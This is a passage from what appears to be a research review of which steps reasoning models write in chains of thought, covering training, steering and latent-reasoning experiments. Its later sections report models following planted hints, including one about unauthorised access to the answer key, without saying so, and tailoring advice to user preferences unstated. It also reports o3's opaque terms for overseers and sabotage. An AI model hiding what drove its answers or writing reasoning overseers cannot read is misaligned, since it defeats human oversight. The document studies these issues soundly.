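| Recognising sarcasm | 62 | 71 | 95 | 146 | 5 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 9 | 85 | 86 | 179 | 39 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 82 | 140 | 55 |
| Tracking three swapped objects | 33 | 63 | 86 | 136 | 37 |
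| Tracking seven swapped objects | 16 | 45 | 56 | 307 | 51 |
| Average of all 25 tasks | 46 | 69 | 85 | 197 | 19 |

After rotation, the model wrote steps mainly where it had to calculate, even though the prompt told it not to show any. In one word problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. With the direct prompt alone, the model answered 121, but with the rotation it wrote $21 + $50 = $71. This is close to what the need account predicts and shows that much of the longer chain was unnecessary under these conditions.

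The accuracy figures need caution because each direction contains information about the correct answer to its own question. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the states by checking whether they led to that answer. On true-or-false questions, a direction could just favour "true" or "false", which would explain both the perfect score and the three-token replies. The short replies on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that the model didn't need to reason. On arithmetic, the model still wrote a calculation, so the direction didn't just make it state the answer. The direction may have started the calculation, supplied part of the result, or both.

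The method also can't yet produce a direction for a new question. Averaging the directions over a whole task left mean accuracy at 46 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for Qwen, about the same as with the direct prompt. Using a program to predict the direction from the prompt did no better. So the experiment shows that a model can write short, useful steps from some hidden states, but not that it can reach those states without help.

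### How much the access account can explain

So far, the J-lens results fit the claim that a specific fact or intermediate result usually has to be in the J-space before a model can report it. They don't establish this for every written step. It is doubtful whether the claim holds for small numbers, and a model may be able to write a well-practised phrase without first having its content in the J-space.

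The lens is also approximate. It has one vector per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no single-token name may not appear at all. It also doesn't show how concepts are related. In the tank problem, a ranking that contained "160", "litres" and "remaining" would not show whether the model had connected them into the statement that 160 litres remain. The researchers can't make sense of some rankings, and don't know whether these are noise or have a meaning they don't recognise. If a written step seems to have no source in the J-space, the lens may have missed the source.

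What a model can put into words also isn't always accurate. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work by the same group, in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. The model may instead have described addition the way people do, as the imitation account would predict.

The larger gap in the access account is that it doesn't explain which ideas the model writes down. Even if the J-space holds only about six separate ideas, the model writes one token per cycle, and some ideas never reach the text. The unwritten "BUT" shows that being present and strongly active isn't enough for an idea to be written. A direct test would record the J-space throughout a long chain of thought and compare the contents that the model wrote with those it left out. It would favour the need account if the written contents were mostly results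 that later steps required, and imitation if they were the ones that textbooks usually state.

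## Experiments that change how models are trained

To learn where a writing habit came from, researchers train copies of a model on different texts or with different rewards and compare what the copies write. They can't learn this from the model's hidden states, which only show what it could have written at some point. Other training experiments limit how much text a model can keep, or replace its words with vectors, to test what information it needs to carry forward.

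### How three kinds of training act on tokens

Imitation usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning, in which training raises the probability of each token in a worked solution, given the tokens before it. The quantity to minimise has one term for every token:

loss = −Σ ln p(token | question and earlier tokens)

An equals sign in the solution adds only 0.01 to the loss if the model already gives it a probability of 0.99, while a "Wait" that the model gives a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Training therefore changes the model most where the solution differs from what the model would have written, whether or not the token helps solve the problem.

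An outcome reward leaves open how much credit each of perhaps thousands of tokens deserves. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group-comparison method described under the reward account, makes no attempt to solve it. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) gives the formula for one attempt at a problem:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

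R is the attempt's reward, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result A, called the advantage, applies to every token in the attempt. Suppose that two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token in a right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. In a right attempt, the decisive calculation, an abandoned approach and the word "so" all get the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every token in an attempt always gets the same credit when only the final output earns a reward and training doesn't discount rewards over time.

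Training with uniform credit doesn't steadily promote useless text. Suppose a phrase with no effect appears in one of two right attempts and three of six wrong ones. It gains 1.73 from the right attempt and loses 1.73 in total over the three wrong ones, so the net effect is zero. Such a phrase becomes more probable only if it appears in a larger share of right attempts than of wrong ones, like "let me double-check" in the earlier example. But the reward doesn't remove it either, so a habit from pretraining can survive. When all eight attempts are right, every advantage is zero, so easy problems don't train the model to write less.

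A length penalty changes this, because useless text now lowers the reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 1 billion parameters received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, its solutions to school word problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because saving 20 tokens raises the reward as much as gaining 10 percentage points of accuracy.

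The penalty also applies to the whole chain, so an essential step in a long chain is penalized as much as a redundant one. Some methods therefore assign credit step by step. VinePPO samples continuations from just before and just after each step and credits the step with the change in average reward, as described in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025). This resembles the resampling that Bogdan and colleagues used to find important sentences. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead measures how much each step raises the probability of the correct answer and puts most of the penalty on steps that raise it little. This method shortened the reasoning by 64 per cent on average while accuracy rose by 5.7 per cent, so the original chains were longer than those problems required.

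### Which content a length penalty removes

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, recorded which kinds of text a penalty reduced. Their penalty depends on how often the model solves the problem:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × share of attempts that are correct

The penalty per token is β multiplied by the share of attempts that solve the problem, so a problem solved one time in ten carries a tenth of the penalty of one solved every time. The share is never set below one attempt, so unsolved problems carry some penalty too. β can be tiny because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every attempt is right, the attempts differ only in length, and the division scales that difference up.

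The researchers trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, in this way for 100 steps. Its solutions to 500 MATH problems shrank from 2,326 tokens to 646, and accuracy fell from 81 to 80 per cent. On the harder AIME competition problems, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22 to 24 per cent. However, the test cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, so the original model probably reached the limit before finishing many of the harder problems.

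They then counted keywords in the two models' responses. The trained model's responses were 49 per cent as long on average.

| Kind of text | Examples of what they counted | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "check", "verify" | 7.1 | 2.4 | 34% |
| Backtracking | "wait", "actually" | 34.9 | 13.3 | 38% |
| Planning | "first", "then", "next" | 24.0 | 10.8 | 45% |
| Problem set-up | "given that", "we have" | 17.1 | 7.9 | 46% |
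| Conclusion | "therefore", "thus" | 36.6 | 17.0 | 46% |
| Repetition | repeated phrases and calculations | 269.3 | 125.9 | 47% |
| Exploration | "what if", "let's try" | 82.9 | 43.2 | 52% |

Planning words fell slightly more than total length did, and more than a third of the backtracking remained, so the figures don't support Xiang and colleagues' conclusions that planning was relatively well preserved and that backtracking nearly disappeared. Checks and changes of course did shrink faster than the rest of the text. The counts are crude, however, since "then" may simply join two calculations. They also have no category for interim results, so it is unclear whether those survived better.

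This fits the reward account, because the same model wrote far fewer checks on the same kinds of problem once the reward changed. The need account could explain the drop only if the model had also learned to do more without writing it out, which seems unlikely to be the whole explanation after 100 steps. Training on pruned chains, described earlier, left the same possibility open.

The original model already used 2.4 times as many tokens on the 30 per cent of problems it found hardest as on the 30 per cent it found easiest, and the penalty raised this ratio to 5.4. The cut-off at 4,096 tokens lowers the 2.4 figure, but training on outcome reward alone had clearly left the model writing much more on easy problems than it needed to.

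### What reasoning training adds to a base model

Models wrote checks and plans before reasoning training existed, because they learned from text in which people do the same. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether reasoning training teaches models new kinds of steps or only when to use the ones they already have. They compared nine reasoning models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their base models.

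For each reasoning model, researchers averaged the hidden states within each sentence of its chains of thought. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each average from a few learned features. They limited it to 5 to 15 features so that each would represent a broad kind of sentence, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector they could add to the base model's hidden states to make it continue text more like the reasoning model.

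Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Before each token, the program compares the two models' predictions. If the predictions agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they differ, the program uses the reasoning model's hidden state to determine which kind of sentence should come next, then adds the matching vector to the base model. The table gives the results for two pairs of 32-billion-parameter models. The first reasoning model was trained only with reinforcement learning, and the second learned by imitating R1's solutions.

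| Reasoning model | Test | Base, % correct | Hybrid, % correct | Reasoning model, % correct | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| R1-Distill | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

The hybrid closed an average of 76 per cent of the gap over four pairs trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives an average of 11 per cent for models trained by imitation, but this includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Without QwQ-32B, the average is about 8.5 per cent.

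Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the program added a steering vector at only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens and left the base model's choice unchanged at the rest. This suggests that pretraining supplied most of the wording and the kinds of step, and the reward changed when they occur.

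The hybrid depends on a finished reasoning model at every token. Even the places where the two models disagree contain information about the problem, so the vectors may not account for all of the gain. Controls show that the vectors matter, because random vectors made the base model worse, and the right vectors in a random order closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap. The low figure for imitation could mean that the models learned new kinds of step or, as the researchers acknowledge, that the method failed to find good vectors for them.

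### Models that keep reflecting with reasoning switched off

If models learn habits by imitation, those habits may also appear where they aren't wanted. Many recent models are hybrids in another sense, because a marker in the prompt switches them between reasoning first and answering directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that this switch doesn't completely separate the two modes. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning block empty but still used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in its answers to the MATH500 problems. With reasoning on, it used them 83,703 times. An older Qwen model without a reasoning mode never used them.

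To find the cause, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on 80,000 examples each. One copy was trained only on R1's long solutions, one only on short direct solutions, and one on a mixture.

| Training examples | Reasoning | MATH500: % correct, tokens | MATH500: reflection words | AIME24: % correct, tokens | AIME24: reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | On | 86.7, 4,341 | 99,149 | 33.3, 12,325 | 14,460 |
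| Mixture | On | 86.1, 4,539 | 105,655 | 29.3, 12,615 | 15,217 |
| Mixture | Off | 77.4, 2,971 | 64,622 | 5.0, 854 | 1 |
| Short only | Off | 53.1, 430 | 0 | 2.3, 583 | 0 |

With reasoning off, the mixed model wrote long answers on MATH500, and this helped it score 24 points higher than the model trained on short solutions. On the much harder AIME problems, its answers were short and nearly always wrong, with only one reflection word in the whole test. If the model wrote such words because it needed them or was unsure, it should have written more of them on AIME than on MATH500. The habit seems to have carried over to only some kinds of question.

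How the training examples were arranged also affected how much the models wrote. When the long and short examples covered different questions, models wrote much less with reasoning off than when both covered the same questions, though accuracy was nearly the same (61 and 62 per cent). Training on the long solutions first and adding short ones later had a similar effect. With 20,000 examples, it reduced the average length on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. The need account does not explain why the amount of writing would depend on which questions the examples shared, but the imitation account does, because the examples are the model's only evidence of when to write at length.

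### Training on reasoning about a different problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate reasoning that had nothing to do with the question. The models had to find a route through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search method called A* solves this task by keeping a list of cells to visit and always choosing the one with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The researchers logged every cell that A* listed or visited, with both distances, and used the log as a chain of thought.

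The experiment used transformers with 380 million parameters, trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some learned from the correct log for each maze followed by the route. Others learned from the correct route but with a log from another maze. The next table gives the percentage of correct routes before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the route. The tests used new mazes of the same type as in training.

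| Training text | Mazes without loops | After reinforcement learning | Cave-like mazes | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the same maze | 79.9 | 89.6 | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Log of another maze | 83.3 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 98.5 |

A model trained on routes without logs solved only 10 per cent of the loop-free mazes. A chain of thought therefore helped a lot even when it came from a different maze.

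The models trained on swapped logs wrote long records of searches that matched no part of the maze they were given, because their training texts had such records at that point. This is among the clearest evidence for the imitation account. It is less clear why the text helped. According to the theorem on filler tokens, text that contains nothing about the maze can add parallel computation but no serial steps. Learning to predict long logs may also have improved the network in some other way. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the logs came from other mazes, and recovered as that share grew. The researchers infer that consistent training text matters more than correct text.

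Outcome reward did not keep the logs correct either. A program replayed each log to check that A* could have produced it. For the model trained on cave-like mazes with their own logs, the share of correct routes that had a valid log fell from 81 to 43 per cent during reinforcement learning, while accuracy rose by 33 points. In mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98 per cent. One mistake makes a whole log invalid, so invalid logs may still have contained much that the model used.

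The experiment is also relevant to the common finding that models write more on harder problems. On the type of maze a model was trained on, the length of its logs had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the true search, which reflects the maze's difficulty. On unfamiliar cave-like mazes, the correlation was 0.02. A model can therefore learn from examples how much to write for familiar problems, without writing more because it needs more computation.

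### Models that must continue from a short text

An ordinary reasoning model can consult everything it has written, so it never has to choose what to keep. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Delethink, that deletes most of the earlier text at regular intervals. The model writes up to about 8,000 tokens, and the software then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 or so. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats up to a total of about 24,000.

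The deletion also clears the cached keys and values, and the network computes new hidden states for the remaining text. Anything the model worked out from the deleted part is therefore lost unless the remaining words reflect it.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with reinforcement learning matched or outperformed a copy trained with access to all its text. It also kept improving when allowed to reason for up to 128,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,000 tokens at a time and 1,000 carried over, it started from a much lower level but still ended above its accuracy before training.

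The researchers describe the model as learning to write, near the end of each stretch, a state that is sufficient for continuing. But models could do much of this before that training. When the software carried 8,000 tokens forward, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS solved 161 of the GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 159 when it kept all its text. Ordinary chains of thought must therefore already restate most of what later steps require, at least every few thousand tokens. So restatements have a use that tests on single steps can miss, although in ordinary operation the model can still consult the earlier text.

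Crosswords were harder and exposed the limits of the untrained method, because the model loses words it has already found unless it writes them out again. Still, Delethink provides little evidence about which individual results the model selects. The software keeps the last tokens whatever they contain, and thousands of tokens leave room for much that the model doesn't need. Good accuracy shows that the carried text was enough but doesn't identify which parts of it mattered.

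*Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (Sung, Hartmann and Zhou, 2026) describes a system called RCMEM, which builds on an earlier design. In that design, a model marks the start of a subproblem, works on it and writes the result, and the software then deletes the working and keeps the result. RCMEM adds commands that let the model explicitly store a value in a numbered place in an external memory and read it back.

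One task was to choose the items with the greatest total value that would fit into a knapsack. The model stored the best value for each combination of available items and remaining capacity, because the same combination comes up repeatedly. This shortened the training solutions for problems with about seven or more items, and the model was more accurate on larger problems than it was without the memory. In a shortest-path task where the method never repeats a subproblem, the memory commands doubled the number of tokens.

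A program wrote the training solutions, inserting a write command whenever a new result was ready and a read command whenever a stored one was available. The model therefore learned what to store by imitation, rather than discovering this itself. The experiment still shows that a model can continue from finished results alone, as Zhu and colleagues found for multiplication.

### What remains when vectors replace words

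Other designs remove the need to choose words. In CODI, a model is trained as teacher and student at the same time. The teacher writes out its steps, while the student produces a fixed number of vectors, each of which becomes its next input. Training makes the student's hidden state just before the answer match the teacher's, but doesn't specify what the vectors should contain.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous result by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With six latent vectors available, the model formed the intermediate results of two-step and three-step problems, which the logit lens and probes could read. On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable.

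The model handled the last input differently. When the researchers corrupted it, restoring the original hidden states at the answer position repaired the answer, but restoring them at the vector positions did not. As the need account predicts, the model took this number directly from the question and used the vectors for an earlier result that the question didn't contain.

It may also explain why early results disappear. Suppose the current result is s and the next two inputs are 10 and 5. The results are then 10s + 1 and 50s + 6, and dividing the second by 50 leaves a remainder of 6 whatever s was. In many problems with a divisor of 50, the early inputs stop affecting the answer in this way, so a model can often find the answer from the last few inputs. When the divisor is a prime number, only an input of zero erases the earlier results. In those problems the model's accuracy dropped, and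 the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read. The model had apparently learned to skip early inputs that didn't affect the answer, and had not learned to carry a complete calculation through its vectors.

Larger latent models, trained on ordinary word problems, keep more of the intermediate results. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied CODI and a similar design, Coconut, in versions with up to 1 billion parameters. They listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector and searched the lists for a complete correct solution, with every number in a usable order. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens at three of the positions were 30, 40 and 70, in that order. Depending on the model, the search found a correct solution for 65 to 93 per cent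 of the problems the model answered correctly, and less often for those it answered wrongly.

These vectors thus contain much the same interim results as a short written solution. Training encouraged this, because Coconut learns by replacing written steps with vectors one after another, and the written solutions here were bare equations. But on two tests of logic, the models almost always gave the same answer without the vectors. When the researchers trained one model to answer with or without vectors, the advantage of the vectors on these tests nearly vanished. The earlier advantage had probably come from training on worked solutions, and the vectors were there because the design always produces them.

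Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, replaced written steps with fixed blocks of special tokens. In their first attempts, the model made little use of the blocks, because during training it could predict each step from the written steps before it. They therefore stopped it from attending to those steps and trained it to predict each one from the blocks. Later they rewarded only the right answer after each block, and the model did as well as or better than other latent designs. Like the models that learned longer silent calculations from an extra training signal, this model kept results in hidden states once training required it.

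### From small models to large ones

An outcome reward with group comparison neither encourages nor discourages, on average, text that has no effect on the outcome, and adding a length penalty discourages that text. This holds at any model size, but the proportions of different kinds of text that training removes may depend on model size. Xiang and colleagues' keyword counts come from one small mathematics model, and a model that can do more without writing it out might lose interim results as readily as checks.

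Training from scratch makes a larger difference, because the maze models started with no language that could give a log meaning, while a large model has been trained on trillions of tokens in which words and facts go together. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mazes, so the effect doesn't require an untrained network. But these results concern a formal notation that the researchers imposed, and they can't show how much of a frontier model's ordinary prose is irrelevant to its answer.

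The evidence on carried-over text is the most relevant to large models, since it includes GPT-OSS with no special training. The knapsack and CODI experiments are the least relevant, because their models were tiny and had to follow a set procedure. The comparison of base and reasoning models falls in between. It included models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the hybrids for imitation-trained models closed more of the gap as size increased, from nothing in the two smallest pairs to almost 20 per cent in the largest. Larger base models may already be able to carry out more of the steps that imitation would otherwise have to teach. If the trend with size continues, training a frontier model to reason would mostly change when it writes a given kind of step, even if it is trained by imitation.

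## What models in use write and what they leave out

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to see how its writing changes, but they can control what is in the prompt. In the most common test of this kind, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint to a wrong answer. Some of the six kinds of hint looked harmless, such as a professor's opinion, while others claimed the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model seemed to have followed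 the hint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the chain of thought referred to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in 39 per cent.

In an invented example of the test, researchers ask a model which planet has the shortest day, and it correctly picks Jupiter. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is Saturn. This time the model writes that giant planets spin fast and that Saturn turns once in under eleven hours, and it picks Saturn. The researchers count the hint as an influence because the answer changed to the hinted option, and they count an omission because the reasoning never mentions the professor. If the model had switched to Mars, they would have dropped the case. The method can miscount, because any change to a prompt can change the reasoning, which may then reach the hinted option by chance.

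### Newer models and different kinds of hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the one a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained almost none of this variation.

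R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. He tried a second method, which accepted any chain that matched certain phrases and sent the rest to three other models.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4, % | Acknowledged, second method, % |
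|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the second method only looked for a matching phrase. So the models almost always mentioned the professor, but in many cases Sonnet did not find that their reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A low score in a hint study can therefore mean that the model mentioned the hint without giving it as a reason.

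### Why a model might leave the hint out

The need account easily explains the omission, because the hint stays in the prompt, where every later cycle can attend to it, and following it takes no calculation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a direct path from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

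The imitation account also predicts the omission, because a textbook solution gives reasons for an answer and rarely mentions that the author was given a hint. The reward account does too, because under an outcome reward, a model that mentions the hint gets no more reward than one that just follows it. Young reports a result from Chen and colleagues' paper in which reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, but the model still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

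All three accounts predict omissions, so what models mention is more informative than what they omit. If models wrote only what they needed, they would rarely mention a hint that states the answer. But 11 of the 12 models Young tested acknowledged hints in more than half of the cases, so something other than need must prompt them to write about a hint.

Models also tend to mention hints more often in their reasoning than in their visible answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model in the same experiment gave the hinted wrong answer, and searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both places in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and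 in none of its 819 answers.

The access account can't explain why such a model leaves the hint out of its answer, because the model has just put the hint into words. Young hypothesizes that training that scores only the answer teaches models to leave out of it anything that might look suspicious. Imitation would also explain the omission, since published answers rarely list such influences. The exact percentages are unreliable, though, because the search words included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can turn up in any long piece of reasoning.

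### Hints that take some working out

The need account predicts that a model will write more if it has to calculate something before it can use a hint. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are not reasoning models but wrote out steps because they were prompted to. The study used 100 problems from each of three mathematics tests and one logic test. In the mathematics problems, the hint quoted a professor and gave either the bare answer or an expression for it. For an answer of 24, an expression with two operations might be 6 × 5 − 6. The table shows how often the models mentioned the hint.

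| Test | Model | Correct bare answer, % | Correct, two operations, % | Correct, four operations, % | Wrong bare answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (word problems) | GPT-4o | 0 | 26 | 39 | 0 |
| GSM-Hard (word problems) | Gemini | 11 | 92 | 89 | 63 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o | 0 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 2 | 87 | 86 | 48 |
| AIME | GPT-4o | 4 | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| AIME | Gemini | 0 | 78 | 76 | 26 |

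Both models mentioned expressions more often than bare answers, as the need account predicts. The paper's claim that correct expressions were mentioned more than 80 per cent of the time on the first two tests is true only of Gemini. GPT-4o may often not have used the expressions, since correct ones raised its accuracy on GSM-Hard by only two or three points.

These rates cover all answers, including those the model would have got right without help, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model used the hint without saying so. GPT-4o's results on the AIME problems come close to proving it. The model solved 18 per cent of the problems without a hint and 71 per cent when a line marked as restricted data gave the answer, but it mentioned that line in only 3 per cent of its responses. About half of its answers must have depended on a hint that it left out. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that training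 on human approval discourages models from admitting that they used privileged information. Another possible explanation is that the line contained an instruction for a research assistant to delete it before prompting the model. A model could treat such a line as meant for someone else.

Gemini mentioned bare-answer hints far more often when they were wrong than when they were correct. This fits the uncertainty account, since a wrong hint is likely to conflict with the model's own result, and the model must then resolve the conflict. In tests on logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. But GPT-4o showed no such difference in mathematics, and Gemini's AIME figure for wrong hints comes from only 35 answers in the required format.

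### The same information in different places

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Their prompts asked for advice and included a cue about the user's preferences, such as political leaning. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to fit the answer to the preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

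The cue was either a summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers placed the same text in either the user's message or the output of a software tool. All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message, and more often for summaries than for raw material. The difference between the user's message and tool output was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Across all models, 43 to 58 per cent of answers followed the preference, depending on the condition, so the models often adapted to cues without saying so.

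The need account doesn't explain why the cue's location matters, because attention can reach the cue equally well in either place. Imitation could explain it, since people replying to a message often respond to what the writer has said about themselves. Training on human approval could produce the same habit.

The effect of raw material seems to contradict the experiment with expressions, because here the models wrote less about information they had to work out. One possible explanation is that a model can recognise a political leaning in a set of emails without calculating step by step. Another, based on the access account, is that the model has to find its own words for the preference when it reads emails instead of a summary that already states it. Testing this would require reading the models' hidden states.

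### What changes when the model tries again

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought is a compressed account and may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They sampled 128 responses to each hinted question from three small models. To measure how often extra attempts would bring out the hint, they took the n responses that followed it, of which c mentioned it, and computed the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it:

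faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 responses mention the hint and we draw 4, the probability that at least one of the 4 mentions it is 1 − C(8, 4)/C(10, 4) = 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67. With a hint from a professor, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses, while it stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models.

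A result of 0.9 is possible even if the model seldom mentions the hint. If every response had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 0.89. Some responses to the same prompt mention the professor and others don't, so random sampling plays a part, as it may have when Sonnet 4.5 wrote in only some runs that a scenario was a test. But extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option, so for those hints the learned policy itself makes a mention unlikely.

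Like Macar and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint. In the planet example, the professor's opinion could lead the model to write about Saturn's fast rotation, and that sentence could then make "Saturn" a more likely answer. So a model can omit information that influences which other facts it writes.

Models also leave things out when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmark questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time.

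### Comparison with people thinking aloud

Psychologists study human reasoning by asking people to say what they are thinking as they work on a problem. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 such remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next remark. The prompt included the student's previous remark, either alone or with the problem, the student's inputs and the tutor's feedback.

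GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer than the students' and stayed closer to what came before. The researchers measured closeness by converting each remark to a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' when it saw only the previous remark, and 0.44 higher when it saw the full context. After one student said "Two atoms", the model methodically reconstructed the whole problem and solved it in several steps. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, behaved similarly.

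Borchers and colleagues attribute this to training texts, which contain many expert solutions and few records of hesitant students. This is a version of the imitation account in which a model imitates what people publish rather than what they say while thinking. It would explain why a model writes connecting steps that a student skips, and why it leaves out the student's confusion.

The study is a weak test of how reasoning models select what to write. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and it was role-playing instead of solving the problem itself. Training on human approval could also have taught it to give full explanations. Reasoning models often write "wait" and abandon approaches, so their text looks less polished than GPT-4.1's. A better test would compare a reasoning model's own chain of thought with what both novices and experts say on the same problems.

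### Unusual wording

Some text in chains of thought resembles neither a textbook nor speech. A paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* collects suggested meanings for some words that o3 uses often. "Watchers" apparently refers to human overseers and "fudge" to sabotage. "Illusions" and "overshadows" seem to change meaning with context.

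The essay explains the drift by comparing reasoning with human languages, which change slowly because listeners still have to understand them. An outcome reward does not require the chain of thought to stay understandable. Young cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first training on worked examples. It mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read.

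This supports the reward account over the imitation account, because few human texts contain such phrases. It doesn't show whether the odd words serve a purpose. "Watchers" could be a useful label that later cycles read consistently, while the repeated "disclaim" could be vestigial.

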